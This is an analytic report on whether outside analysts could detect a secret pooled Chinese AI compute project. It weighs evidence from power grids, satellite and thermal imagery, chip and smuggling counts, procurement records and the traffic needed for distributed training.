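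After some days of argument Reeves recognised one panel. The Kama hydroelectric station had 24 small generators, which needed an unusually long panel, and he knew the pattern of its outgoing lines from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the substation's panel too, and then the stations beyond it. He checked his reading against what a British delegation had seen on a visit in 1957. If certain dots stood for generators, one station had eight and another five, which matched the delegation's count.

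The rest took about five months. Reeves remembered using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. He also had some luck. A book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals appeared late in 1958, and he found another copy of the *Ogonëk* picture that showed slightly more of the top edge, from which he inferred that there was a large substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

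The anniversary book also gave the length of a power line that supposedly ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant, rather than Sverdlovsk. Pictures from a camera balloon that had come down off Iceland showed that the line bypassed the industrial town, so the big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura had only the two nuclear sites to supply.

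In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, and the Kyshtym reactor 150 MW, give or take 30%. The unidentified complex seemed to use up to 100 MW. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites, and the pictures showed that his estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk was only about 10% too high.

### Would it work on China?

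The enrichment plant drew the same power as case A but sat on a much smaller grid. CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a photographic-intelligence report from 1961, estimates the region's capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant took around 15% of it. Supplying that much power required large lines and power stations, and their builders kept writing about them in newspapers and engineering journals. Censoring each item separately did little to hide the power supply, because Reeves could combine a hundred of them.

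This part of the method applies well to China. Chinese companies and officials describe their power projects in detail, including the voltage of the lines and the number of switching stations at Zhongwei. Analysts now also have satellite images, whereas Reeves had stray balloons. An analyst who suspected a particular campus in a western prefecture could probably estimate its power supply at least as well as Reeves did.

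Reeves also had two advantages that an analyst of Chinese AI would lack. The CIA had already located the sites and wanted only their power consumption, whereas the analyst would have to search a country that built more than three gigawatts of data-centre load in a year. Reeves could also estimate roughly how much uranium an enrichment plant produced from the power it used. A gigawatt of chips may be training one national model, training twenty private ones, or answering users' questions, and power use alone would not show which.

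### What the grid shows in each case

In case A, grid data is good evidence that the capacity exists. The campus needs new power lines before it opens and would greatly increase a prefecture's electricity demand afterwards, and supplying its power privately would leave large traces elsewhere. But this data does little to show whether Beijing is pooling compute, since Chinese companies are building or planning sites of the same size for themselves.

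Case B would leave a much smaller trace in electricity use. Huawei hardware equivalent to 100,000 H100s, spread across 20 existing sites, would draw about 300 MW in total. If those sites had been about as busy as the national average of 71.4% and the project ran them at full capacity, their combined load would rise by at most 85 MW, or about 4 MW per site. No published data series would show an increase that small. An analyst with second-by-second readings from several sites might notice their loads dipping together whenever a shared training run stopped, but only grid companies and operators hold such readings.

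In case C the monthly electricity bill may not change. A cluster that used to serve customers might show a flatter daily load curve after switching to training, because its load would no longer drop while users slept. If the cluster had already been training its owner's model, the curve would not flatten.

Electricity evidence therefore supports the view that a new giant campus is too large to hide, but it offers almost no support for similar claims about the other two cases. It also favours the view that outsiders will see the machines without knowing what they are for. Reeves ran into the same limit at Nizhnyaya Tura, where he could work out that the complex used up to 100 MW but could not tell from that figure that the site made and stored nuclear weapons.

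## What satellite images can show

If power lines suggest that a site is a data centre campus, an analyst can buy satellite images of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Coarser images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites are free. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of large AI data centres, uses Sentinel-2 images at 10 metres per pixel, which is enough to make out the halls, the substation and the bare ground where the next building will go.

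Photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest price, and the pictures would be out of date within months. Independent analysts therefore mostly photograph places they already have a reason to look at. Intelligence services have their own satellites and can presumably do better than any open research.

### From a photograph to a number of chips

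Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a site's computing capacity. They usually start their search for sites with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of the county until they saw a large area of newly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for a Meta campus in Ohio.

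Analysts next check that the building is a data centre. From above, data halls and warehouses both look like large pale boxes. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. A data centre has cooling units on the roof or alongside, rows of backup generators and a substation close by. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, so Epoch AI looks for the cables coming out of that building.

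Sentinel-2 passes over often enough to date land clearing and roof construction. Telling whether a finished building is running requires sharper images. Satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smudges. Epoch AI used these smudges and the cars parked outside to conclude that a second AI building at Huawei's Horinger campus had opened by May 2026. Two months earlier, the building had cooling towers but no water vapour above them, and a crane was still over the roof. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), an entry on a campus in Hebei province, describes chillers with snow in their fan openings in December 2025. Those units were probably idle, because warm air would have melted the snow. Other opening dates are rougher estimates. For VNET's campus at Ulanqab, Epoch AI assumes that a building opens three months after its structure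 is complete.

The power estimate comes from the cooling equipment, which has to remove about as much heat as the chips use electricity. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units, and count or measure the fans, which takes images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI has compared the size and fans of hundreds of cooling products with the capacities in their specifications, so it can estimate how much heat each unit removes. It then uses two formulas:

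IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by the computing equipment's. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the site listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

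An analyst needs information that isn't in the photograph to estimate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and network equipment. It usually infers the type of chip from records of chip ownership by company, and assumes that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. For Horinger, Xataka reports a result of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

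### How far off the estimates can be

The same cooling unit can run at different settings, and manufacturers' specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, or half, though Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. At two sites where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity, the model was nearly perfect. Elsewhere, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch AI thinks a power estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 170 MW, that range is 121 to 238 MW. These checks probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers tuned it using the reference values after finding larger errors.

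Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data halls have no obvious external fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

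Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images can't show chips indoors but thinks they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

Two of Epoch AI's Chinese entries support Heim and Pilz's point about chip type. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus and Horinger are about the same size, judging by their cooling equipment, with 169 MW and 170 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei has only 32,000 H100-equivalents and Horinger has 81,000, because it believes Alibaba filled Zhangbei with Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with American export rules. If it is wrong about the chip, its estimate of Zhangbei's computing power could be too low by a factor of two or more, and better images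 would not correct the error.

### How small a site can be

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to pick out data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, reports that the program found every site in the sample that drew more than 10 MW. It missed the four smaller sites, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites is a very small sample for locating the program's detection floor, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true floor could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the program found. That number matters because a program that misses one large site in five would still find a dozen in a row about 7% of the time. False alarms also matter in a national search, because a program that wrongly flagged 1% of, say, 500,000 large buildings would give analysts 5,000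 false leads to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give a physical reason to expect a detection floor near 10 MW. That much power runs about 10,000 H100s, which fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or chiller plants. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Cooling towers may be less unusual in Chinese industrial districts. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

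*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. With deliberate concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out, though the paper concludes that the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and they say that deliberate concealment needs much more research. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones would escape detection, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

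The detection threshold depends on heat, so a project using Huawei's less efficient chips would need roughly three times as many sites to stay below it.

### What heat adds

Thermal infrared cameras measure the heat a surface gives off, so even at night they can show whether a building is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a foreign analyst can't easily fly a drone over Inner Mongolia.

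Thermal images from orbit are much less detailed than ordinary photographs. Those from the American Landsat satellites, which are free, have a resolution of about 100 metres. A hall of 120,000 square metres, the size of the largest in Ulanqab, would cover about 12 pixels. SatVu, a British company, advertised a resolution of about 3.5 metres for its first satellite, launched in 2023. The same hall would then cover nearly 10,000 pixels, but the images would still be too coarse to count the fans on a chiller. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that the company can detect when a data centre starts up, regardless of weather. The claim about weather is doubtful, since thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

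Thermal images are most useful for judging how full a site is. Counting the cooling units gives the maximum heat a site could remove, and most sites produce less. Epoch AI says data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. Chinese sites may run well below that. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) cites an estimate by Tencent that China's computing centres use less than 30% of their AI chips' capacity on average. A hall with all its chillers but few working chips would look finished in an ordinary photograph but cool in a thermal one.

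Thermal images reveal almost nothing about a data center's purpose, because a chip gives off the same heat per watt whether it is training a model or answering users. Repeated images might in principle reveal the steady load of a training run, but air temperature also changes over the day, and a satellite can image the site only briefly on each pass.

### Inner Mongolia

In a study published on 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put Huawei's Horinger campus at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI has since listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to between 5 and 6%.

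The study checked its cooling-based power estimate against the capacity of the substation and backup generators. According to Xataka, the cooling equipment implied 286 MW for four densely cooled buildings, three of which were running, while the substation could supply 304 MW and the generators 230 MW. Generators often cover less than the full load, so the figures are reasonably consistent. The number of chips is less certain because it also depends on how full the racks are. Epoch AI uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the whole Horinger development zone, which may not hold for Huawei's buildings.

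The images also helped distinguish AI halls from ordinary ones. Builders cleared the land for all three parts of the campus at the same time, but only the western and southern parts later received the heavy cooling that AI chips need. An analyst who judged AI capacity by the campus's floor area would have overestimated it.

Local officials told the news agency EFE that the zone has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, ABC Color reports. The projects include complexes for China Mobile and two state banks. Official documents put the zone's AI computing at 146,000 petaflops, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops of 8-bit computing. If officials count 16-bit operations, which these chips perform at half the speed, Huawei's campus would account for about 55% of the zone's total. If they count 8-bit operations, either the official figure or the satellite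 estimate is wrong.

The Chinese energy company Envision is building an even larger site, its Galaxy Campus, at Ulanqab. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* summarises a study of the campus by Al Jazeera's open-source unit. Satellite images from July 2025 show farmland and a small village on the site. About fifteen months later, the first phase was in service and Envision was still building the others. The company plans to reach more than 2 gigawatts, twice the size of case A.

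Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) announced this campus's opening on 6 August 2026 and said it could hold a million AI chips. Satellite images are more useful for checking such claims than for discovering the campus. Lebanon24 says Envision handed the first phase, with about 200 MW, to its customers only in late October. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, which draws on a September visit by SemiAnalysis, gives 120 MW for the first part. Images from August and October that showed how many fans were turning could help settle which figure is closer. But Galaxy has no central chiller plants, because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. Analysts would have to identify the equipment that releases the heat before counting it, or they might repeat the Wisconsin mistake.

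### Xinjiang and the limits of the database

In 2025, Bloomberg investigated plans for data centres in China's western deserts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the investigation found that Chinese companies intended to equip 39 sites, mostly in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States restricts from sale to China. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* (2025), which covers the same investigation, puts the number of sites at 36 and mentions a very large one at Yiwu, a county in eastern Xinjiang.

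Together, the chips would draw about 150 MW, or less than 4 MW per site if the companies spread them evenly. Clymer's program would probably miss a site that small. A large facility at Yiwu would be easier to find, but it would leave even fewer chips for the other sites. The plan involves more Nvidia chips than the 100,000 often used to illustrate a frontier training run, yet satellite images might show it as one or two recognizable campuses and dozens of unremarkable buildings.

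Satellite images could show whether the companies built the halls, but not whether the Nvidia chips arrived. In China, a hall is not good evidence that they did. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* points out that China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

Few Chinese sites have been studied as closely as Horinger. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Only three were Chinese, according to Globaïa, which attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns that the count doesn't measure where companies are building. The campuses at Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have 236,000 H100-equivalents, about 13% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China.

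Differences in public records probably explain much of the gap. American local governments often publish the air-quality permits that data centres need for their diesel generators, and these permits list the number of generators and their power. Publication varies a great deal elsewhere. Epoch AI's database also began with American sites and has only recently expanded. The size of Chinese sites doesn't explain the gap, because Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

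This gap would be fairly cheap to reduce. Imaging 10 square kilometres around each of the roughly 1,000 Chinese data centres that Everlyn and colleagues mapped would cost about half a million dollars, at $50 per square kilometre. But the images would cover only sites that somebody has already listed. Epoch AI's method starts from announcements and news, so its successes are weak evidence that analysts could find a campus nobody had mentioned.

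### The silo fields

The missile silos discovered in 2021 are a better test of whether analysts can find sites without a tip. No company had announced them, and they were in remote desert. That June, Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 nearly identical construction sites near Yumen, roughly three kilometres apart. Shelters hid the digging at many of them, but they also helped to identify the sites, because analysts had already seen the same kind of shelter at a missile training area near Jilantai.

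Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami a month later. Builders had put up shelters at only about 14 positions, but the layout of the cleared ground suggested the field would eventually have around 110. Both groups were small and worked from commercial images.

Missile silos are easier to recognise than data centres, since no business builds a hundred identical shelters in a grid in the desert. A state would have more ways to disguise or bury a data hall, and the hall's purpose can also change without any building work.

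Data centres are easier to find than missile silos in another respect, because they have to get rid of heat for as long as they run. Analysts who miss a data centre's construction can therefore still find it later, whereas a finished silo can sit for years without drawing much power or producing much heat. Photographs don't show, however, whether there is a missile under a silo lid or how many chips are in a data hall.

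### A campus, a network and a redirected cluster

In case A, satellites would almost certainly record the construction of an above-ground gigawatt campus. The first buildings at Horinger, VNET's Ulanqab campus and Galaxy each took 12 to 20 months to go from cleared or open land to operation, and Sentinel-2 would photograph such a site dozens of times in that period. Analysts could estimate the campus's power to within a factor of about 1.4 if they recognised the cooling equipment. They would know less about its computing power, and might know nothing about who was using it. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus but marks both as "speculative", even though that site is in the open and has a named operator.

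Global Times reports that more than a dozen firms plan projects in Ulanqab alone, so one more campus there would be little evidence of a pooled effort. A gigawatt campus that no company had claimed would be stronger evidence, because Chinese companies and local governments usually advertise their campuses. Sharp images can also show fences, guarded entrances and staff housing, like those in the *AI 2027* scenario, though state banks and telecom carriers also have reasons to guard their data centres.

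Case B is harder because analysts may already know about the sites. If 20 sites shared a run that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents, each would be slightly above Clymer's 10 MW with Huawei hardware and below it with Nvidia's. Even perfect images of all 20 would not show that they were training one model. Epoch AI groups buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart into one data centre and says they may or may not share a network, so the same uncertainty exists within one campus.

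In case C, analysts would have the best chance of noticing anything at a cluster that had been partly idle, because a large new training run would make more fans run and warm the roof. If Tencent's estimate of chip use is right, China may have many such clusters. However, the added heat could also mean that the cluster's owner had found more customers.

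## What chip counts and purchasing records can show

Satellites can't photograph chips through a roof, but a factory made every one of those chips and somebody bought it. Some analysts therefore look for hidden capacity by taking stock. For a single country the sum is:

Unaccounted capacity = domestic production + imports − exports − chips traced to known owners

If the inputs are right, the result is an upper bound on what anyone could be hiding.

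*How to Catch a GPU* applies this method worldwide. It uses Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million have been traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips. The paper uses that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

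The 20.2 million must be a count of H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. A million H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or 1.3 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

The Chinese figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents is China's entire official stock rather than a remainder. It is 5.5% of 20.2 million, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category and has not yet broken the total down by company, so it includes ByteDance's chips along with any secret holdings. The figure therefore rules out very little hidden capacity in China, since 1.12 million H100-equivalents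 of Huawei hardware would fill about three campuses the size of case A.

The worldwide sum is also too imprecise to reveal a Chinese project. Epoch AI estimates Google's own chips alone at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those two figures is larger than China's whole official stock. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the researchers found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This mistake had added around a million H100-equivalents to the world total.

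### Chips missing from the count

A count of China's chips alone avoids errors about American companies, but it relies on worse data. Epoch AI can base its Nvidia estimates on the revenue Nvidia reports to investors, and estimates that China has officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from the company since 2022. Most of the other chips in the official stock are Huawei's, and outsiders know Huawei's output mainly from press reports and analysts. A 20% error in an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents would be 140,000, more than a 100,000-chip training run would need.

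Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the database behind the ownership figures, covers five chip designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, but their total computing power depends on how fast the chips are. They would amount to 1.25 million H100-equivalents if the average chip matched Huawei's 910C, and about 410,000 if it had a quarter of an H100's speed.

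Smuggled Nvidia chips are a further gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is based on two calculations. The first started with the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, and gave 700,000.

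Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves some 50,000 missing. Nobody has established that they went to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

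The weakest input to the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80%. That range is suitably wide, but the estimate still depends partly on a judgement about how well smugglers avoid detection.

Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The imports may appear in Chinese statistics because selling these chips isn't illegal in China, even though buying them breaks American rules. Epoch AI uses customs data and domestic production to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. The official stock plus the median smuggling estimate comes to between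 8 and 9%, which is fairly close, although the two methods cover slightly different periods.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the ownership count excludes. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are. Some arrangements also leave little trace in cloud traffic. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home.

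Beijing would take a serious risk if it ran a secret national project on rented foreign machines, because their owners could inspect them or switch them off. Rented capacity could still help such a project indirectly, since private companies that moved their own work to Malaysia would free chips in China for the state to use.

ChinaTalk tried to check its count of chips by estimating how much compute China's AI workloads need. The chip count, which includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services, came to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and the workload estimate came to 2.8 million. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because ChinaTalk acknowledges that the workload estimate involved much more guesswork. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its own comparison of countries' AI computing as lower bounds.

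### What even a perfect count would leave open

Under a treaty that tracked chips from the factory, outsiders might know the owner of every chip in China. This would not help them detect the state redirecting a private cluster (case C), because the owners would stay the same. It would not help them detect linked sites (case B) either, if those sites kept their owners.

Rented compute causes the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so a Chinese national project that rented from China Mobile would be missing from the list, as OpenAI and Anthropic are.

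A chip count is more useful for ruling out very large projects. The zone in *AI 2027* would need 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the central estimate of all the compute in China in 2026.

Even case A would take a large share of new supply. According to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Epoch AI estimates that the official Chinese stock grew from 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, an increase of about 460,000 a year. At that pace, filling the campus with Huawei hardware in a single year would use 70 to 87% of the new chips, and other buyers would have to wait. The share would be smaller if Huawei's output had grown a lot since then or if the project also used smuggled chips.

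### What buyers and suppliers publish

Purchasing records can supply some of the detail missing from a national total. When a state carrier or a local government invites bids for AI servers, the notice normally identifies the buyer and describes the equipment, and a later notice names the winner. A listed supplier may report a large contract in its accounts. A company that issues bonds to build a data centre has to tell investors what the money is for, and sometimes who will rent the building.

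Orders for transformers and chillers can give early warning, as tenders for substations do. The type of optical equipment ordered can suggest whether a buyer wants to connect machines within one hall or across distant sites, although telecom carriers buy a lot of this equipment anyway. None of these orders shows that the AI chips have arrived.

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, is the largest public attempt to map Chinese AI data centres from such open sources. Strider is a private company that sells intelligence to businesses and governments. SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a non-profit that works to strengthen America's position in AI. The study urges the United States to match the urgency of China's buildout, so both organisations had some reason to prefer large numbers.

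Strider searched for sites that Chinese sources call "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and say are used for machine learning or similar work. It found 207 that Chinese organisations owned and had announced before March 2025. Of these, 106 were at least partly operating and 101 were only announced. Where it could, Strider recorded each site's address, opening date, computing capacity, owners, operators and technology suppliers. It listed 318 organisations, including 228 companies and 77 government bodies, most of them local.

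The study's headline figure is 750 exaflops of computing, far above the official target of 105 exaflops of AI computing by 2025. But more than half was at sites that had only been announced, and Strider counted unfinished projects at their maximum planned size. Strider also mixed 16-bit and 32-bit figures because many sources didn't give the precision. If the 350 exaflops at operating sites were all 16-bit, they would equal about 350,000 H100s. The study also shows signs of haste, giving the number of sites with a known capacity as 184 in one place and 170 in another, while its own breakdown adds up to 168.

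The search could find only sites that somebody had publicly described as AI centres, so it would miss a hall that a military customer called a logistics depot. It may also have missed some publicly described sites, since an analyst at a government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. But records can reveal sites that satellites can't. Strider could list the owners and the 2,000-petaflop capacity of the Hainan Subsea Intelligent Computing Center, which is 30 metres under water.

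### Reading one entry

Strider's entry on the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in 2022, covers most of what an analyst would look for in a tender.

The buyers are two state-owned companies that set up the centre with Huawei for about $1.5 billion. Their names suggest a local project, but an analyst would want to check who owns them. The centre is in an industrial park in Chengdu's Pidu district, a location precise enough for ordering a satellite image.

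The chips are Chinese-made x86 processors and accelerators called DCUs. This is odd because Huawei is a partner, which on its own would suggest that the centre used Huawei's Ascend chips. The centre may have both kinds, or the entry may describe two facilities as one. The answer would change any estimate of the centre's power use or computing capacity.

The entry doesn't give the number of chips. The investment sets only a loose upper limit on that number, since it presumably also paid for land, buildings and cooling.

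The centre also advertises "smart military" services, such as drone development and the analysis of combat data. These services do not suggest a secret national project, because a centre that advertises a range of services is looking for customers, and a pooled project would have to turn customers away. Strider found military, defence or sanctions ties at 88 of the 856 organisations it screened, a total that includes parent companies. Its definition of a tie includes being a registered supplier to the army, which is weak evidence of who uses the chips.

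### Shrinking access

Foreign researchers can see less of this material than they could a few years ago. On 1 April 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign access to some collections, including theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. By that spring, Wind, a leading seller of Chinese financial data, had also stopped giving some foreign clients company-registration records, which analysts use to trace a buyer to its parent company.

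These restrictions are poor evidence of pooling because they affect records on every industry, but they do make missing records harder to interpret. If an analyst can't find a tender for a new campus, the purchase may be secret, the buyer may be a private company that never had to publish one, or the database may no longer be accessible from abroad.

### Pooling or ordinary expansion

In an ordinary expansion, many companies buy chips separately. Each has its own budget, orders for its own sites and expects to use or rent out the capacity. They buy what they can get, so they end up with a mix of chips. A surge in total orders would fit this pattern well, and so would a shift to Huawei hardware, since the government already pushes data centres to use domestic chips.

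Pooling would be more likely if a new state-backed buyer with no customers of its own ordered one type of chip for several sites on the same schedule. A large order from China Mobile would be much weaker evidence, because a national carrier has commercial reasons to buy in bulk. The evidence would be stronger if chip deliveries to private companies fell at the same time, even as Huawei's output kept rising. Those companies would have to explain the shortage to investors and customers, so some sign of it could reach outsiders even if the state's purchases were secret.

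In case B, purchases of network equipment for sites that already have chips would be evidence of pooling, particularly if one organisation paid for equipment at sites belonging to several others. In case C, there may be no purchases. The state might sign a long lease for an entire private cluster, and the owner, if listed, might then report a large new customer without naming it. If the state instead ordered the owner to provide the cluster, the accounts might not show a new customer at all.

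## What fibre links between data centres can show

Linked sites (case B) must exchange data to train one model. Usually, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every step, the sites have to average their corrections to the model's parameters (its internal numbers), or the copies diverge. Only case B sends this traffic across the country. On a single campus (case A) it stays on the campus's own cables, and a private cluster redirected where it stands (case C) already has the cables it needs.

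### How much data the sites exchange

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), and a full set of corrections is about the same size. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange corrections after every step. Each site must then send 2 TB, or 16 terabits, every ten seconds, which needs a connection of 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s). If the sites exchange corrections only once every hundred steps, the average rate falls to 16 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

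The best-known way to exchange less often is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Every site starts from the same parameters and trains alone for a set number of steps, H. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved and average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared parameters at the last exchange, and θ_m is site m's parameters H steps later. A second optimisation step uses Δ to update the shared model, and all the sites start again from the result.

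This divides the total traffic by H, but it doesn't lower the peak, as Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out. In the example, all 2 TB must still be sent at once every hundred steps. A 16 Gbit/s line would need 1,000 seconds to carry it, as long as the hundred steps take, so sites that stopped to wait would spend half their time idle. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so the line carries a fairly steady stream.

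Sites can also compress the corrections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Its developers compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. If the same compression worked on the trillion-parameter example, it would reduce 16 Gbit/s to about 110 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a little over twice the average upload speed of a Chinese broadband connection.

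### How far the research has got

Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind by Rahman's count, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 took about seven times as much computation, and OpenAI's GPT-5 took well over a hundred times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. Earlier tests were smaller still. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites results for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for models above 100 billion parameters and claims a 357-fold increase in training speed. That figure makes sense only as a comparison with ordinary training over the same slow connections, because spreading chips out doesn't make them calculate faster.

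Researchers disagree about how much low-communication training methods reduce model quality. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) cites experiments in which these methods worked better as models grew, and in some settings outperformed ordinary training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the averaging step as the weak point, because copies that have trained separately for a while don't combine well.

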